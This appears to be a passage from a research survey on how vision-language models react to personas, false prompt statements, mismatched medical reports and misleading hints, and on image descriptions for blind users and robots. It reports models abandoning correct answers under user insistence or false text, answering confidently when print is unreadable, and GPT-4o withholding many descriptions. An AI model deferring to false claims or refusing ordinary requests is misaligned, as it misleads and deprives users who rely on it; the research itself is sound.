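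Marketing researchers found a similar gap between noticing a visual feature and reacting to it as people do. Tsai and Lai (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Perceiving*, repeated six experiments on logos and images with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, using personas that matched the age and gender of the original participants. The models always noticed the feature under study, such as a logo's shape, but no configuration reproduced more than two of the six human effects. In one case, a model judged a product with an angular logo to be more comfortable than the same product with a round one, the reverse of what people thought.

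Describing the original theory or results in the prompt moved the average answers toward the human ones, but the answers still had less than half the spread of the human answers. A company testing a new logo has no such results to put in the prompt, because it is running the test to get them.

### Describing blur and showing it

The blur test is the cleanest comparison because it imposes the same visual limitation through either the image or the persona. In the original experiment, four people with normal vision saw grayscale photographs for 200 milliseconds each, at eight levels of blur, and chose the object's category from 16 options. Chen gave 14 models 160 photographs per level. A model saw either the blurred photograph with no persona or the sharp photograph with a persona stating the visual acuity that matched the blur.

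At an acuity of 20/165, people named 59% of the objects correctly. Gemini got 61% right when it was given the blurred photographs, and 98% to 99% when it was given sharp ones and the prompt only described the blur. At the strongest blur, 20/940, people did no better than chance, about 6%. With the persona, the models still got between 84% and 98% right.

The persona description's effect on recognition stayed within ±0.20, the margin for counting it as no effect, in all 14 models. Blurring the photographs lowered accuracy in every model. In seven of them, including Gemini, Opus and Sol, accuracy fell as much as it did for people.

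For Gemini, Chen also tried the persona wording of Natalie and colleagues, eight example answers from people, and step-by-step reasoning. None of these changed the result. Descriptions of noise and of four other image changes did not change it either. The persona did lower the confidence that the models reported, even though their answers stayed the same.

The models could also estimate how much blur reduces people's accuracy. When Chen asked them how accurately people with each level of visual acuity would name the objects, the estimated loss in accuracy was 0.80 times the actual loss for Gemini, 0.82 times for Sol and 0.98 times for Opus.

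A model can match people's average accuracy and still fail on different photographs. Chen measured this with κ, which compares the observed agreement on successes and failures with what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a model and a person each get 60% of the photographs right, chance alone would make both right or both wrong on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of them. The highest κ between a model and people was 0.35, which in this example would raise that share to 69%. Between two people it was 0.40, or 71%. On blurred photographs, the best-matching model thus resembles a person about as much as another person does.

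The reading study suggests that models will sometimes give wrong answers to fit a persona, since Gemini, Opus and Sol stopped copying legible sentences. The prompt in that study gave both a print size and an acuity, and comparing them gives a rule for when to stop. An acuity alone gives no such rule for which photographs of dogs or bicycles to get wrong.

The human comparison is limited because the participants were four sighted people glancing at blurred photographs, rather than people who have lived with low vision for years. Chen also had to assume how much of the visual field a photograph covered in order to convert blur into acuity. These choices could change the size of the human loss, but a persona effect of about zero would still be smaller than any substantial loss.

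### Inside the open models

Chen next looked for effects of the description that the answers did not reveal, first by measuring the probability that four open models assigned to the correct object. This was 0.94 to 0.95 both with and without the blur persona, so the persona was not bringing the models close to a different answer. Strongly blurring the photograph reduced the probability to between 0.05 and 0.10.

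The second check used *linear probes*. A linear probe takes a vector from one of the model's layers, called a hidden state, multiplies each of its numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Researchers fit the weights on some photographs and test the probe on others. If the scores identify the object in a new photograph, the hidden state contains that information in an easily accessible form.

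Chen probed three models, placing the persona before the image, where it could alter how they processed it. The object was as easy to identify with the blur persona as without it, whereas blurring the image itself removed most of the information about the object.

Another probe measured how blurred a photograph was. Its reading rose in step with real blur, but a description of the same blur raised it by at most 17% as much in Gemma-4-12B, 8% in Qwen3-VL-8B and 4% in InternVL3.5-8B. The persona did change the hidden states, but in a direction about 80 degrees from the change caused by real blur (cosine similarity 0.1 to 0.2).

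A probe may find nothing because it is too weak, so Chen added an instruction to name a different object, which was certain to matter. It changed 82% to 99% of the answers, and the probes detected the change. The probes could still miss information that is not arranged along a single direction, but the unchanged probabilities make it unlikely that any such information influenced the answers.

These results don't show what happens inside Gemini, Opus or Sol, because their developers provide access to the answers but not the hidden states, and identical answers can come from different processes. A closed model might leave the image information untouched, as the open ones do, represent the described blur and then disregard it, or reason that a person with poor sight could still guess the object. The three probed models have only 8 to 12 billion parameters, and in one of the other studies Gemini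 responded to a persona in a way one would not have expected from the blur results.

### An age persona and visual illusions

That study used ten types of visual illusion and answers from 256 people. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, small fins at the ends of two lines make one line look longer than the other. For both people and models, Chen measured the effect as the error rate when the surroundings mislead minus the error rate when they help. The table gives each model's effect as a percentage of the human effect.

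| Model | Its own answers | Its estimates of people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 1% | 76% |
| Sol | 8% | 65% |
| Gemini | 20% | 85% |

The images rarely misled the models, but the models estimated fairly accurately how often people are misled. Prompting Gemini to answer as a young adult raised the images' effect on its own answers from 20% to 84% of their effect on people. Gemini also tended to make errors on the same images that mislead people (correlation 0.52). The persona barely changed the answers from Opus and Sol.

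This result shows that a persona can make a model err like a person. Chen interprets it as Gemini recalling which way people err and answering accordingly. The 84% figure fits this interpretation because it is almost exactly what Gemini, without the persona, estimated for people. The age persona also failed to reproduce the measured differences between age groups, as if Gemini had treated "young adult" as meaning any person. Without access to Gemini's hidden states, however, no one can rule out that the persona changed how it processed the lines.

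Gemini could estimate the effects of both blur and illusions, but its persona answers reproduced only the effects of illusions. The number of possible answers may explain this. With two lines to choose from, knowing which way people err is enough to give their answer. Knowing that 41% of people fail at a given blur level isn't enough to tell which photographs they miss or what they say instead. The models' estimates for single photographs were indeed worse, recovering 0.42 to 0.74 of the human loss.

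The persona made Gemini less accurate at judging which line is longer. The persona prompt did not mention eyesight, mistakes or illusions, so a developer would have had little reason to expect this.

Estimates are not a safe replacement for persona answers. Gemini and Opus overestimated the Zöllner illusion, a weak effect in which parallel lines appear tilted, by a factor of four to five. The Poggendorff illusion, in which a diagonal line seems to shift as it passes behind a bar, misleads people strongly, but Gemini and Sol predicted almost no effect. Finding these errors required the human data.

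A model's own answers can also match people's for the wrong reason. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a relative effect of 0.99 on the Müller-Lyer illusion, but only outward-pointing fins misled it, while both inward- and outward-pointing fins mislead people. The model seems to have counted part of the fins as part of the line. Moving the fins 24 pixels away from the line removed 82% of the effect.

### Where a persona would look

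Shin's experiments with simulated gaze on web pages also included traits related to perception. On six pages, none of six such traits had a detectable effect on where Qwen3.5-9B predicted the person would look. As in the blur test, the model could state traits without acting on them. When asked directly, it reported nearly all of the persona's traits as expected.

Even the effect of interests may be weak evidence of how the model processes the page. Shin compared the viewing times that the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-4B, gave in its answers with its internal attention, which determines how much each part of the image contributes to the next word. When the model first wrote a note about the person's interests, the share of viewing time it gave to the relevant section rose by 18 to 19 percentage points, but the share of attention on that section in the later layers rose by at most one point.

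Shin then blocked the later layers from attending directly to the section while the model wrote its answer, and the note still kept 86% of its added effect for fashion and 46% for travel. Much of the change in reported gaze therefore seems to come from the text of the note. The evidence is incomplete, because information about the section can still reach the answer through other parts of the input, and six of the twelve predictions Shin made in advance about attention were wrong.

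Eye-tracking recordings of viewers whose interests are unknown can show whether the simulated gaze looks human, but not whether it matches people with the persona's interests. In the two smaller Qwen models, the note made the gaze slightly less human-like. Fine-tuning on recorded gaze worked better. The fine-tuned models' gaze matched that of each page's viewers about as specifically as other people's gaze did, and it still shifted with the persona's interests.

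## When the prompt states a situation or a fact about the image

Chen's prompts about blurred vision described the viewer, and the models still named objects correctly. A prompt can also describe the scene, its background or the reason for the question. Unlike a persona, a statement about the scene can be false, so how a model should respond depends on what the prompt states. The examples below are invented and concern a chest X-ray.

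| Added to the prompt | Type of statement | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| "The patient has had a fever and a cough for a week." | True and relevant | The diagnosis |
| "Last year's X-ray of the patient's knee was normal." | True but irrelevant | Nothing |
| "There is fluid around the left lung." (There is none.) | False | Nothing, though the model should point out the conflict |
| "We have two minutes to decide on treatment." | Purpose | What the model mentions first, and at what length |

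### When a change is right

Suppose that a white patch on an X-ray appears in 80% of people with a certain disease (its sensitivity) and is absent in 90% of people without it (its specificity). Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person with the patch has the disease:

P(disease | patch) = (sensitivity × prior) / (sensitivity × prior + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior))

The prior is the probability of disease before anyone looks at the X-ray. If it is 10%, the probability after seeing the X-ray is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. If the patient's history raises the prior to 50%, the probability after seeing the X-ray is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 89%. A model is therefore reasoning correctly if it calls the disease uncertain for the first patient and likely for the second, even though their X-rays are identical.

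The patch is equally visible in both cases, however, so the history should not change the answer to "Is there a white patch?" If it does, a doctor who combines the model's answer with the history counts the history twice. For example, a suggestive history might make the model report patches more readily, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of only 60%. With a prior of 50%, a reported patch would then mean a 69% chance of disease (0.45 / 0.65), but a doctor relying on the model's usual sensitivity and specificity would calculate 89%.

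Unclear images are an exception. When a patch is so faint that it might be noise, the model can reasonably use the history to judge how likely the patch is to be real, but it should say that it is unsure. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) found that eleven open models weigh the clarity of an image against the strength of their expectations, and rely on the image less when it is blurred. But the models sometimes followed their expectations even when the image was sharp.

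### Questions that assume something false

A prompt can convey a false fact without asserting it. "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" assumes that there is a cap. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, used such questions to separate errors caused by the prompt from errors of recognition. For each of several thousand COCO photographs, they asked about:

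- an object in the photograph, such as a baseball bat
- an unrelated object that is absent, such as a statue
- a plausible object that is absent, such as a baseball cap
- a detail of the plausible object, such as the logo on the cap

The first three questions are controls that only ask whether the object is there. The team found plausible objects by measuring how much more often two objects appear together than chance would predict. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For the last question, a correct answer is one that rejects the assumption.

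| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Plausible absent object | Detail of the absent object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.9 | 89.2 | 58.5 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.3 | 96.6 | 85.3 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.1 | 95.2 | 80.7 | 64.4 |

When asked directly whether there was a cap, Qwen2-VL usually answered correctly that there was none, but it often described one when the question presupposed it. Two other open models, InternVL3.5-8B and Molmo-7B-D, showed the same pattern. Khayatan and colleagues conclude that the models rely too heavily on the prompt and on which things usually appear together, and that poor vision is a minor cause of the errors.

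The controls support this conclusion, with two reservations. The first three questions are yes-or-no questions, while the last is about a detail, so the answer format changes along with the assumption. The team also used Qwen2-VL-7B itself to settle doubtful cases when deciding which objects were absent. An object that this model tends to detect when it is absent was therefore more likely to count as present, which may have raised the model's recognition scores.

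As a remedy, the team fine-tuned the models on pairs of answers, one faithful to the image and one hallucinated, to make the faithful answer more likely. Pairs whose answers differed clearly counted up to three times as much as pairs whose answers were nearly the same. LLaVA then rejected 84.7% of the false assumptions, up from 5.9%, and Qwen2-VL rejected 82.8%, up from 58.0%.

The training also made the models accept fewer true assumptions. On a separate benchmark with equal numbers of true and false assumptions, Qwen2-VL rejected 75% of the false ones after training, up from 19%, but accepted only 70% of the true ones, down from 88%. The original LLaVA accepted all the true assumptions and more than 99% of the false ones, so it was hardly checking them. After training, it handled a little under three quarters of each kind correctly. Khayatan and colleagues argue that false claims about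 objects do more harm than excessive caution in safety-critical uses. That depends on the object, because wrongly denying that a hazard exists can also be dangerous.

Newer models may need the remedy less. A Qwen3-VL model rejected 81.6% of the false assumptions without it.

### A report from the wrong patient

In medicine, the text that accompanies an image is usually there for good reason. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, tested what happens when that text is wrong. They gave eight models 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them normal, each with its clinical report, and asked whether the X-ray was abnormal. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two versions of MedGemma, Google's open medical model.

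In one condition, the team replaced the report with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. In another, they kept the report and swapped the X-ray, but still counted the original diagnosis as correct, so an unchanged score means the model relied on the text. They also tested the model with only the report and with only the X-ray. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Input | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen2-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
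|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching X-ray and report | 83 | 83 | 81 | 78 |
| Wrong report | 18 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong X-ray | 82 | 82 | 80 | 78 |
| Report only | 83 | 83 | 80 | 78 |
| X-ray only | 67 | 68 | 50 | 50 |

When every X-ray came with a report from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro got almost exactly 17% right. A program that ignored the X-rays and read only the reports would also get 17% right, if it got 83% right when the reports matched. Restrepo and colleagues attribute this to training on far more text than images, which leads models to rely on language even when visual evidence is available.

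Relying on the report is less foolish than the result suggests. Suppose that GPT-5 reaches the right answer 83% of the time from the report and 67% of the time from the X-ray, and that the two kinds of error are independent. When report and X-ray point to different answers, the report is right with probability

(0.83 × 0.33) / (0.83 × 0.33 + 0.17 × 0.67) ≈ 0.71

A model that can't read X-rays well should therefore usually side with the report. In the experiment, the report was wrong in every conflict, which rarely happens in a hospital. The answer key also favors text, because software extracts its CheXpert labels from radiologists' reports. Still, a hospital that adds such a model as a second reader gets little more than the first reader's report repeated, including its mistakes.

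Irrelevant text did much less damage to the strongest models. The team added up to five invented earlier reports, on a brain, an abdomen, a wrist, a knee and a previous chest X-ray. Their findings were always the opposite of the current image's, so an abnormal chest X-ray came with normal earlier reports. With all five, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%, while LLaVA's fell from 79% to 66%. The starting scores differ from those in the table because the prompts were different. The earlier chest X-ray report isn't really irrelevant, though, since a doctor would want to know about it.

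### Does the source of a statement matter, or its place?

A model may follow a false statement because of who supposedly wrote it or because of where the text appears. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tested both explanations on two small medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B. Each model wrote its reasoning about a medical image. Another model then changed one clinical detail, for example from "present" to "absent", so that the reasoning implied a different answer.

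To test the effect of the source, they put the edited text into the prompt under four labels and kept every other word the same. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed.

| Label | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| "Your own earlier finding" | 18.4 | 45.9 |
| "Evidence" | 38.0 | 46.9 |
| "A senior radiologist's note" | 26.8 | 46.1 |
| "A medical student's note" | 25.3 | 42.5 |

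In a related test, rewording the reasoning without changing any clinical fact altered fewer than 3% of the answers, so the models were responding to the changed detail. MedGemma followed the senior radiologist's note slightly more often than the student's. LLaVA-Med did not clearly distinguish between the two, but labels did affect it, since it followed text labeled "Evidence" 11 points more often than the senior radiologist's note.

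To test whether the position of the edited text mattered, Bhowal and colleagues inserted it where the model's own reasoning normally goes, as if the model had just written it. LLaVA-Med then gave the answer the text implied 73.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% when the text was in the prompt. For MedGemma, the figures were 61.6% and 55.9%.

The instructions in the prompt version were to use only the evidence text, while those in the reasoning version were to rely only on the image. This difference should have made the model follow the text more when it appeared in the prompt, so it can't explain the opposite result. The role also changed, from "medical VQA assistant" to "radiologist", and the study did not test the effect of that change separately.

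The effect of placement is not always in this direction. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) put a false sentence, such as "The walls of the bathroom are blue", either at the end of the user's prompt or at the start of the model's reasoning. They tested ten open models and counted only questions that a model answered correctly both without the sentence and with a true version of it in its reasoning. The table shows how often the models still answered questions about everyday photographs correctly when given the false sentence.

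| Model | False sentence in the prompt | False sentence in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 63.5% | 16.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 37.4% | 83.6% |
| Average of ten models | 51.5% | 47.1% |

Kimi-VL resisted misleading statements far better when they came from the user than when they were inserted into its own reasoning, and Gemma-4 showed the opposite pattern. Inserting a neutral sentence into the reasoning left about 94% of the answers correct, so the interruption alone did not cause the errors.

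False sentences in the prompt did much less harm on charts and mathematics problems, where the models still got about 89% right. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a false number clashes with the other numbers on the page, while a bathroom wall could plausibly be any color. The models also caught contradictions within text more easily. When a written description replaced the photograph, they overcame the false sentence in their reasoning 86% of the time, compared with 50% with the image.

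A user who claims expertise does not have a consistent effect either. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) took 920 questions that eleven older models had all answered correctly, then sent each model a message arguing for a wrong answer. GPT-4o answered correctly 26% of the time after flat insistence and 86% of the time after a message from a supposed image-processing expert. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, with 59% after insistence and 17% after the expert's message. The expert's message also contained arguments about the picture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of claimed expertise. GPT-4o may have checked those arguments against the image, which a bare assertion would not prompt it to do.

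### Good hints, bad hints and newer models

Following the text in a prompt helps a model when the text is true. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colors of polygons in 100 pictures. The model got 50 right without help. It got 96 right when a written hint and marks on the picture both pointed to the correct option, and 2 right when both pointed to a wrong one. A test with only true hints would have made the model look almost perfect, even though the hints supplied the answers.

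In another condition, the prompt attributed the hint to an earlier annotator and warned that it might be incorrect. Qwen2.5-VL still chose the wrong option on 43 of 49 pictures, as often as without the warning. However, it mentioned the hint more often in its explanations, which would have given a reader some clue to where the answer came from.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues also ran small tests on three current models, all from the cheaper end of their families. The table shows how often each model switched to the wrong option when both the hint and the marks pointed to it, counting only questions the model had answered correctly without them.

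| Model | Color of an object in a photograph | Color of a polygon | Art style or visual similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-luna | 0 of 48 | 12 of 34 | 19 of 22 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 49 | 15 of 36 | 19 of 21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | – | 20 of 42 | – |

On the photographs, Qwen2.5-VL followed the false hints in 57 of 68 cases, while GPT-6-luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 almost never did. But the three newer models still followed them on 35% to 48% of the polygons, so false hints can mislead them even on simple questions about color. The two models tested on art style and similarity followed the hints most often on those questions, where the answer is more a matter of judgement. This resembles the finding in *Believing Is Seeing* that models rely on an image less when it is unclear. However, the samples are small and the test settings varied.

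Unusual scenes are harder for vision-language models. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) used 499 pictures that contradict common sense and added a false sentence supporting the commonsense answer. GPT-5.1 scored 26.3% without the false sentence and 7.9% with it, even though the prompt told it to prioritize the image. On ordinary photographs, false text lowered its score from 64.0% to 39.1%.

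How the false text was written made a large difference. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the original sentences. When GPT-4o wrote new ones for 100 of the unusual pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0%. The 7.9% therefore applies to one set of detailed, confident falsehoods, and other false statements may do far less harm.

### Getting a model to check the image first

Telling a model to trust the image is not a reliable fix. The instruction did not stop the false sentences from misleading GPT-5.1, and Restrepo and colleagues found that it made no meaningful difference to how models handled the wrong patient's report.

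Lai and Huang had more success by splitting the task into two requests. The model first describes the image without seeing the added text. It then receives the description and the text and answers the question, with instructions to prefer the description when it is confident. GPT-5.1's score on the unusual pictures rose from 7.9% to 84.2%. The score was 63.7% when the first request also included the false text, so withholding the text accounted for about 20 points of the gain and the two-step procedure for most of the rest.

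The method does not suit every model, and it lowered one Qwen3 model's score from 77.8% to 68.0%. The main test also contained only false text, which favors any procedure that gives text less weight. A hospital would need to know how often the method discards a correct report.

Lyu and colleagues measured a similar drawback in a simpler remedy. They added "Let me check this condition against the image" after the inserted sentence in the model's reasoning. On everyday photographs, this raised the share of false sentences that each of the ten models overcame by 2 to 15 percentage points. On charts, when the inserted sentence was true, Qwen3.6-35B answered every question correctly without the added line but got about 20% wrong with it. Fine-tuning on examples of successful checking worked better. It raised the share of false sentences that InternVL3.5-8B overcame from 61% to 88%, and the model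 still answered more than 93% of the questions correctly when the sentence was true.

### Purposes and personas

A stated purpose is the least studied of the four cases. No published study appears to have varied the purpose alone, since the emergency and leisure prompts in Farzulla's first experiment also changed what the model had to list. An emergency is a good reason to mention doors and stairs first, but not to report a door that isn't there. Urgent questions also often include assumptions, such as "I have 30 seconds, where is the exit?", which assumes there is an exit. A model that describes absent baseball caps may also describe an absent exit, but it is unknown whether urgency makes this more likely.

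A wrong report in the prompt lowered GPT-5's score by 65 percentage points, while Farzulla's personas barely changed the descriptions. The two studies used different images, models and measures, so their numbers can't be compared to show whether facts in a prompt influence models more than personas do.

Restrepo and colleagues come closest to testing both on the same images. One of their four prompt wordings, which they call role-play, begins "You are assisting" and tells the model to prioritize the image. Switching from the neutral wording to this one had no meaningful effect on the answers, while switching the report reversed most of them. GPT-5's agreement with itself across all four wordings was 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the published score does not isolate the role-play wording. The role is also so mild that it hardly counts as a persona. A role such as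 "You are a radiologist who has been sued for missing a tumor" might well change the answer for a borderline X-ray, but the study did not test one like it.

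## What blind users and robots need from a description

A blind person who doubts a model's description of a photograph has to check it some other way than by looking, whereas a doctor who doubts a model's reading of an X-ray can look at the X-ray again. A robot may act on a description before anyone has checked it. For both the blind person and the robot, an error that a sighted reader would catch at a glance can lead directly to an action.

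### What blind people want to know

Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, recorded how people use such descriptions in daily life. In late 2024, 20 blind or low-vision people spent two weeks with VisionPal, an app the team modeled on Microsoft's Seeing AI. When they took a photograph, GPT-4o described it in one sentence, and they could then ask questions about it. They asked questions in 375 of 551 uses.

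The most common goal was to identify something (21% of uses, with each participant weighted equally). Reading text, numbers or graphics came next (14%), then checking a visual feature (9%), such as whether pomegranates looked ripe. One participant was moving house and asked where a particular delivery box was. Another, on a treadmill, checked that her guide dog was still nearby, and a potter wanted to know how his sculptures looked to sighted people.

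People could ask different questions about the same photograph of a kitchen table, so which objects a description should include depends on the user's goal. A persona doesn't specify that goal, because one person can have many. One participant found that the app provided information so slowly that using it felt like "pulling teeth".

In *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People*, Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles (2025) tried to guess a blind user's goal from the photograph. Gemini 2.5 Pro described 92 photographs without seeing the question a blind user had asked about each one. When the prompt included four questions that blind people had asked about similar photographs, the descriptions answered the user's question 76% of the time, compared with 63% without those examples.

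A model can choose the right detail and still misread it. For a photograph of a thermostat set to 75 degrees, the model reported 77 degrees with the extra questions and 73 without them.

The form of the description also matters for walking outdoors. In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, Kim, An and colleagues (2025) asked six blind or low-vision people to rate descriptions of street scenes. The participants wanted a short overview followed by the details, with directions and with distances in meters or steps. GPT-4o mini often added generic warnings to watch out for cars, which they found of little use. They disagreed about how much detail was enough.

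The descriptions also made the participants less afraid, which is good only if the descriptions are accurate. The team's larger evaluation therefore checked directions, distances and hazards against the image. The checkers were sighted, so they could verify that a car was on the left but not whether the description would help a blind person.

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Focus Where It Counts* that the order in which a description mentions objects matters as much as whether it mentions them, because a listener may act before hearing about the hazard. They trained a version of LLaVA to mention the most important objects first. In their example, the original model begins with people crossing a street, while the trained one begins with the crosswalk.

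The two descriptions in that example also disagree about the traffic light, which is more serious than the difference in object order. In the original description, a green light gives pedestrians the right of way, but in the new one the light is green for cross traffic and vehicles may still be moving. A pedestrian who relied on the wrong description could step in front of a car. Jaccard similarity would miss both differences if the two descriptions listed the same objects.

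### How often the answers are wrong

In the diary study, 92% of GPT-4o's opening descriptions contained no false statement. Its answers to questions were much less reliable. The team judged that the photographs contained enough information to answer 549 of the questions. GPT-4o answered 57% of these correctly and another 6% correctly but incompletely. Its answers to 22% contained something false, and it declined to answer most of the rest.

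GPT-4o had the most trouble with text. Excluding refusals and failed requests, it gave 118 answers to questions about text, and 54 of them (46%) contained false information. Some errors, such as a wrong cooking time or a dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg, were hard to notice without seeing the label. GPT-4o tended to answer confidently even when the print was unreadable. On questions about where something was, nearly a third of its answers were at least partly wrong.

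The app's refusals were inconsistent. One participant could not get an answer about eye color, while another received a full transcription of a letter about his salary. So the information users can get can vary a great deal, even when the app uses the same prompt for everyone.

These rates come from a model that is more than two years old, and current models probably read labels better. The participants were also experienced users, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the app alone. Beginners might ask different questions and catch fewer mistakes.

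Moving scenes are a harder test than photographs. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT's Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025), Chang, Natalie and colleagues had eight blind or low-vision people try ChatGPT's live video in nine real-world scenarios. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues report that exploratory work by Chang's group found that GPT-4o-based systems handled simple questions about still scenes well, but failed when the scene was changing and the user wanted spatial guidance.

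### How users notice errors

Participants in the diary study rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average. Only 26 of their 446 trust ratings were in the lowest two categories, although GPT-4o gave 122 answers containing something false. The counts don't match one to one, because an entry could contain several questions and some entries had no rating, but many false answers probably did not reduce trust.

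Low ratings usually came from people who had discovered the error, either by acting on the answer or by asking someone sighted. One participant asked whether a cheese had blue mold on it, and the app answered no, but a friend standing nearby could see the mold. Without the friend, the participant might have rated the answer highly. Another participant got the wrong seat number on a plane, which caused confusion during boarding.

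The 26 regular users interviewed for *Misfitting With AI* (2024), who are blind, check an app's descriptions by trying it in familiar, low-risk settings, using their other senses, switching between apps and asking sighted people when it matters. These checks take time and don't catch everything. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites an experiment in which blind and low-vision people used a prototype to recognize cans, bags of chips and other common foods. They noticed only half of its errors, even after repeated attempts, possibly because the packages felt alike.

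Comparing several descriptions helps blind users considerably in spotting unreliable claims. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, asked 15 blind or low-vision people to identify unreliable claims about nine difficult images. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each described every image three times, using the same prompt throughout. Participants received one description of an image, all nine descriptions, or a combined version showing where the nine agreed and disagreed.

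| What participants received | Claims flagged per image | Perceived reliability, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| Nine descriptions | 2.24 | 4.76 |
| Combined version | 2.62 | 3.93 |

Participants' extra suspicion was mostly justified. Excluding matters of opinion and irrelevant comments, 91 of the 104 claims they flagged in the combined version (88%) were false or unsupported, compared with 18 of 23 (78%) in the single description.

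When participants could compare several descriptions, inconsistencies between them accounted for about 95% of the claims they flagged. Looking for inconsistencies fails when all the models make the same mistake. It could also mislead people if the descriptions came from different personas. A listener who hears that a table is for meals and then that it is a barrier might wrongly conclude that one description is false.

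The team mentions personas and paraphrases as sources of variation but tested neither. They do give an example of how much wording can matter. When asked whether some clothes matched, Gemini answered that they didn't really, but when asked whether they went well together, it called them "a fairly standard casual combination". A user who asked only one of these questions would have no reason to suspect that the other would get a different answer.

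In research presented by the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB, 2024), blind users also tended to blame a model's poor answers on their own prompts or photographs. One said, "If I get a bad response, I gave it a bad prompt." Another thought that Be My AI, the AI describer in the Be My Eyes app, had confused left and right hands because the image had not uploaded correctly.

If a developer's persona caused the error, this explanation would be wrong and would lead the user to retake a good photograph. Nobody appears to have measured how often that happens, but users would have little chance of identifying a hidden system prompt as the cause.

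### Telling the model that the user is blind

Assistive apps already use this kind of situational framing. Be My AI's system prompt, which appears in the 92-photograph study, begins by stating that the model is assisting a blind person. It also tells the model to suggest calling a sighted volunteer whenever it is unsure. This is a sensible safeguard, but it works only if the model detects its own uncertainty. GPT-4o often failed to do so with unreadable text, although VisionPal's prompt did not tell it to suggest a volunteer when unsure.

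VisionPal prompted the model to give information useful to a blind or low-vision person and leave out anything obvious to them. This could spare the user needless details, such as the fact that they are holding a cup, but the model could also omit a step by wrongly treating it as obvious.

No published test appears to compare a prompt that mentions a blind user with a neutral one on the same images. In the 92-photograph study, both conditions included the line about a blind user, so the improvement from 63% to 76% came from the added questions. The diary study also had no neutral prompt against which to compare its error rates. The wrong seat number shows that a false answer can have consequences, but not that the framing contributed to the error.

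The nearest controlled comparison varied what the prompt said about the person in the picture, not about the person asking. Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, had 15 models describe 200 synthetic photographs of people. The neutral prompt asked only for a description of the person. Nine other prompts added "considering they may have" and a type of disability. A language model then compared each disability-prompt description with the neutral one and noted whether it contained new speculation.

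In an example from the study, the neutral description is of a person working in a tidy office with a calm, professional atmosphere. When the prompt mentions a possible mental health disorder, the description changes to one in which the same person seems "withdrawn and tense" and the lighting may reflect emotional strain.

| Model | New speculation | Partly or fully declined to describe |
|---|---|---|
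| Gemma-3-4B | 94% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4 | 37% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 42% |

GPT-4o speculated least, but partly because it so often declined to give a full description. A blind user would have lost information either way.

The added phrase arguably prompts the model to interpret the person in light of the disability, and the study had no baseline for the effect of changing the wording. The judging model was given only the texts, so it could identify a new inference but not check it against the photograph. The results show that one phrase about a disability can change what a model infers about a person, but not that telling a model the user is blind has the same effect.

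Users can also add context themselves. In *Say It My Way*, researchers taught 11 blind people several ways to steer a model, including stating the style they wanted or what they intended to do, and then followed how they used Be My AI for ten days. Stating an intention accounts for varying goals more directly than a fixed persona does, but it requires more dictation. Many participants in the diary study avoided speaking to their phones in public, so they might not do this where they need it most.

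### From a described object to a robot's action

In some robots, a VLM lists the objects in view, a planner chooses an action, and a controller moves the arm or wheels. A persona that changes the list could change which action the planner chooses. If the list leaves out a chair, the planner can't choose to move it. If the list describes a table only as a barrier, a planner choosing where to put a tray may ignore it. Even a synonym can cause problems when the controller has learned only one name for the object.

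SayCan, a system that Google researchers presented in 2022, was an influential early way of limiting such errors. The robot had a fixed list of skills, such as picking up a sponge or going to the table. A language model estimated how likely each skill was to be a useful next step for the user's request. A second model estimated from the robot's current surroundings how likely the skill was to succeed. The robot chose the skill with the highest product:

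score = P(useful step | request) × P(success | current situation)

It carried out that skill, added it to the text and repeated the calculation until the best next step was to stop.

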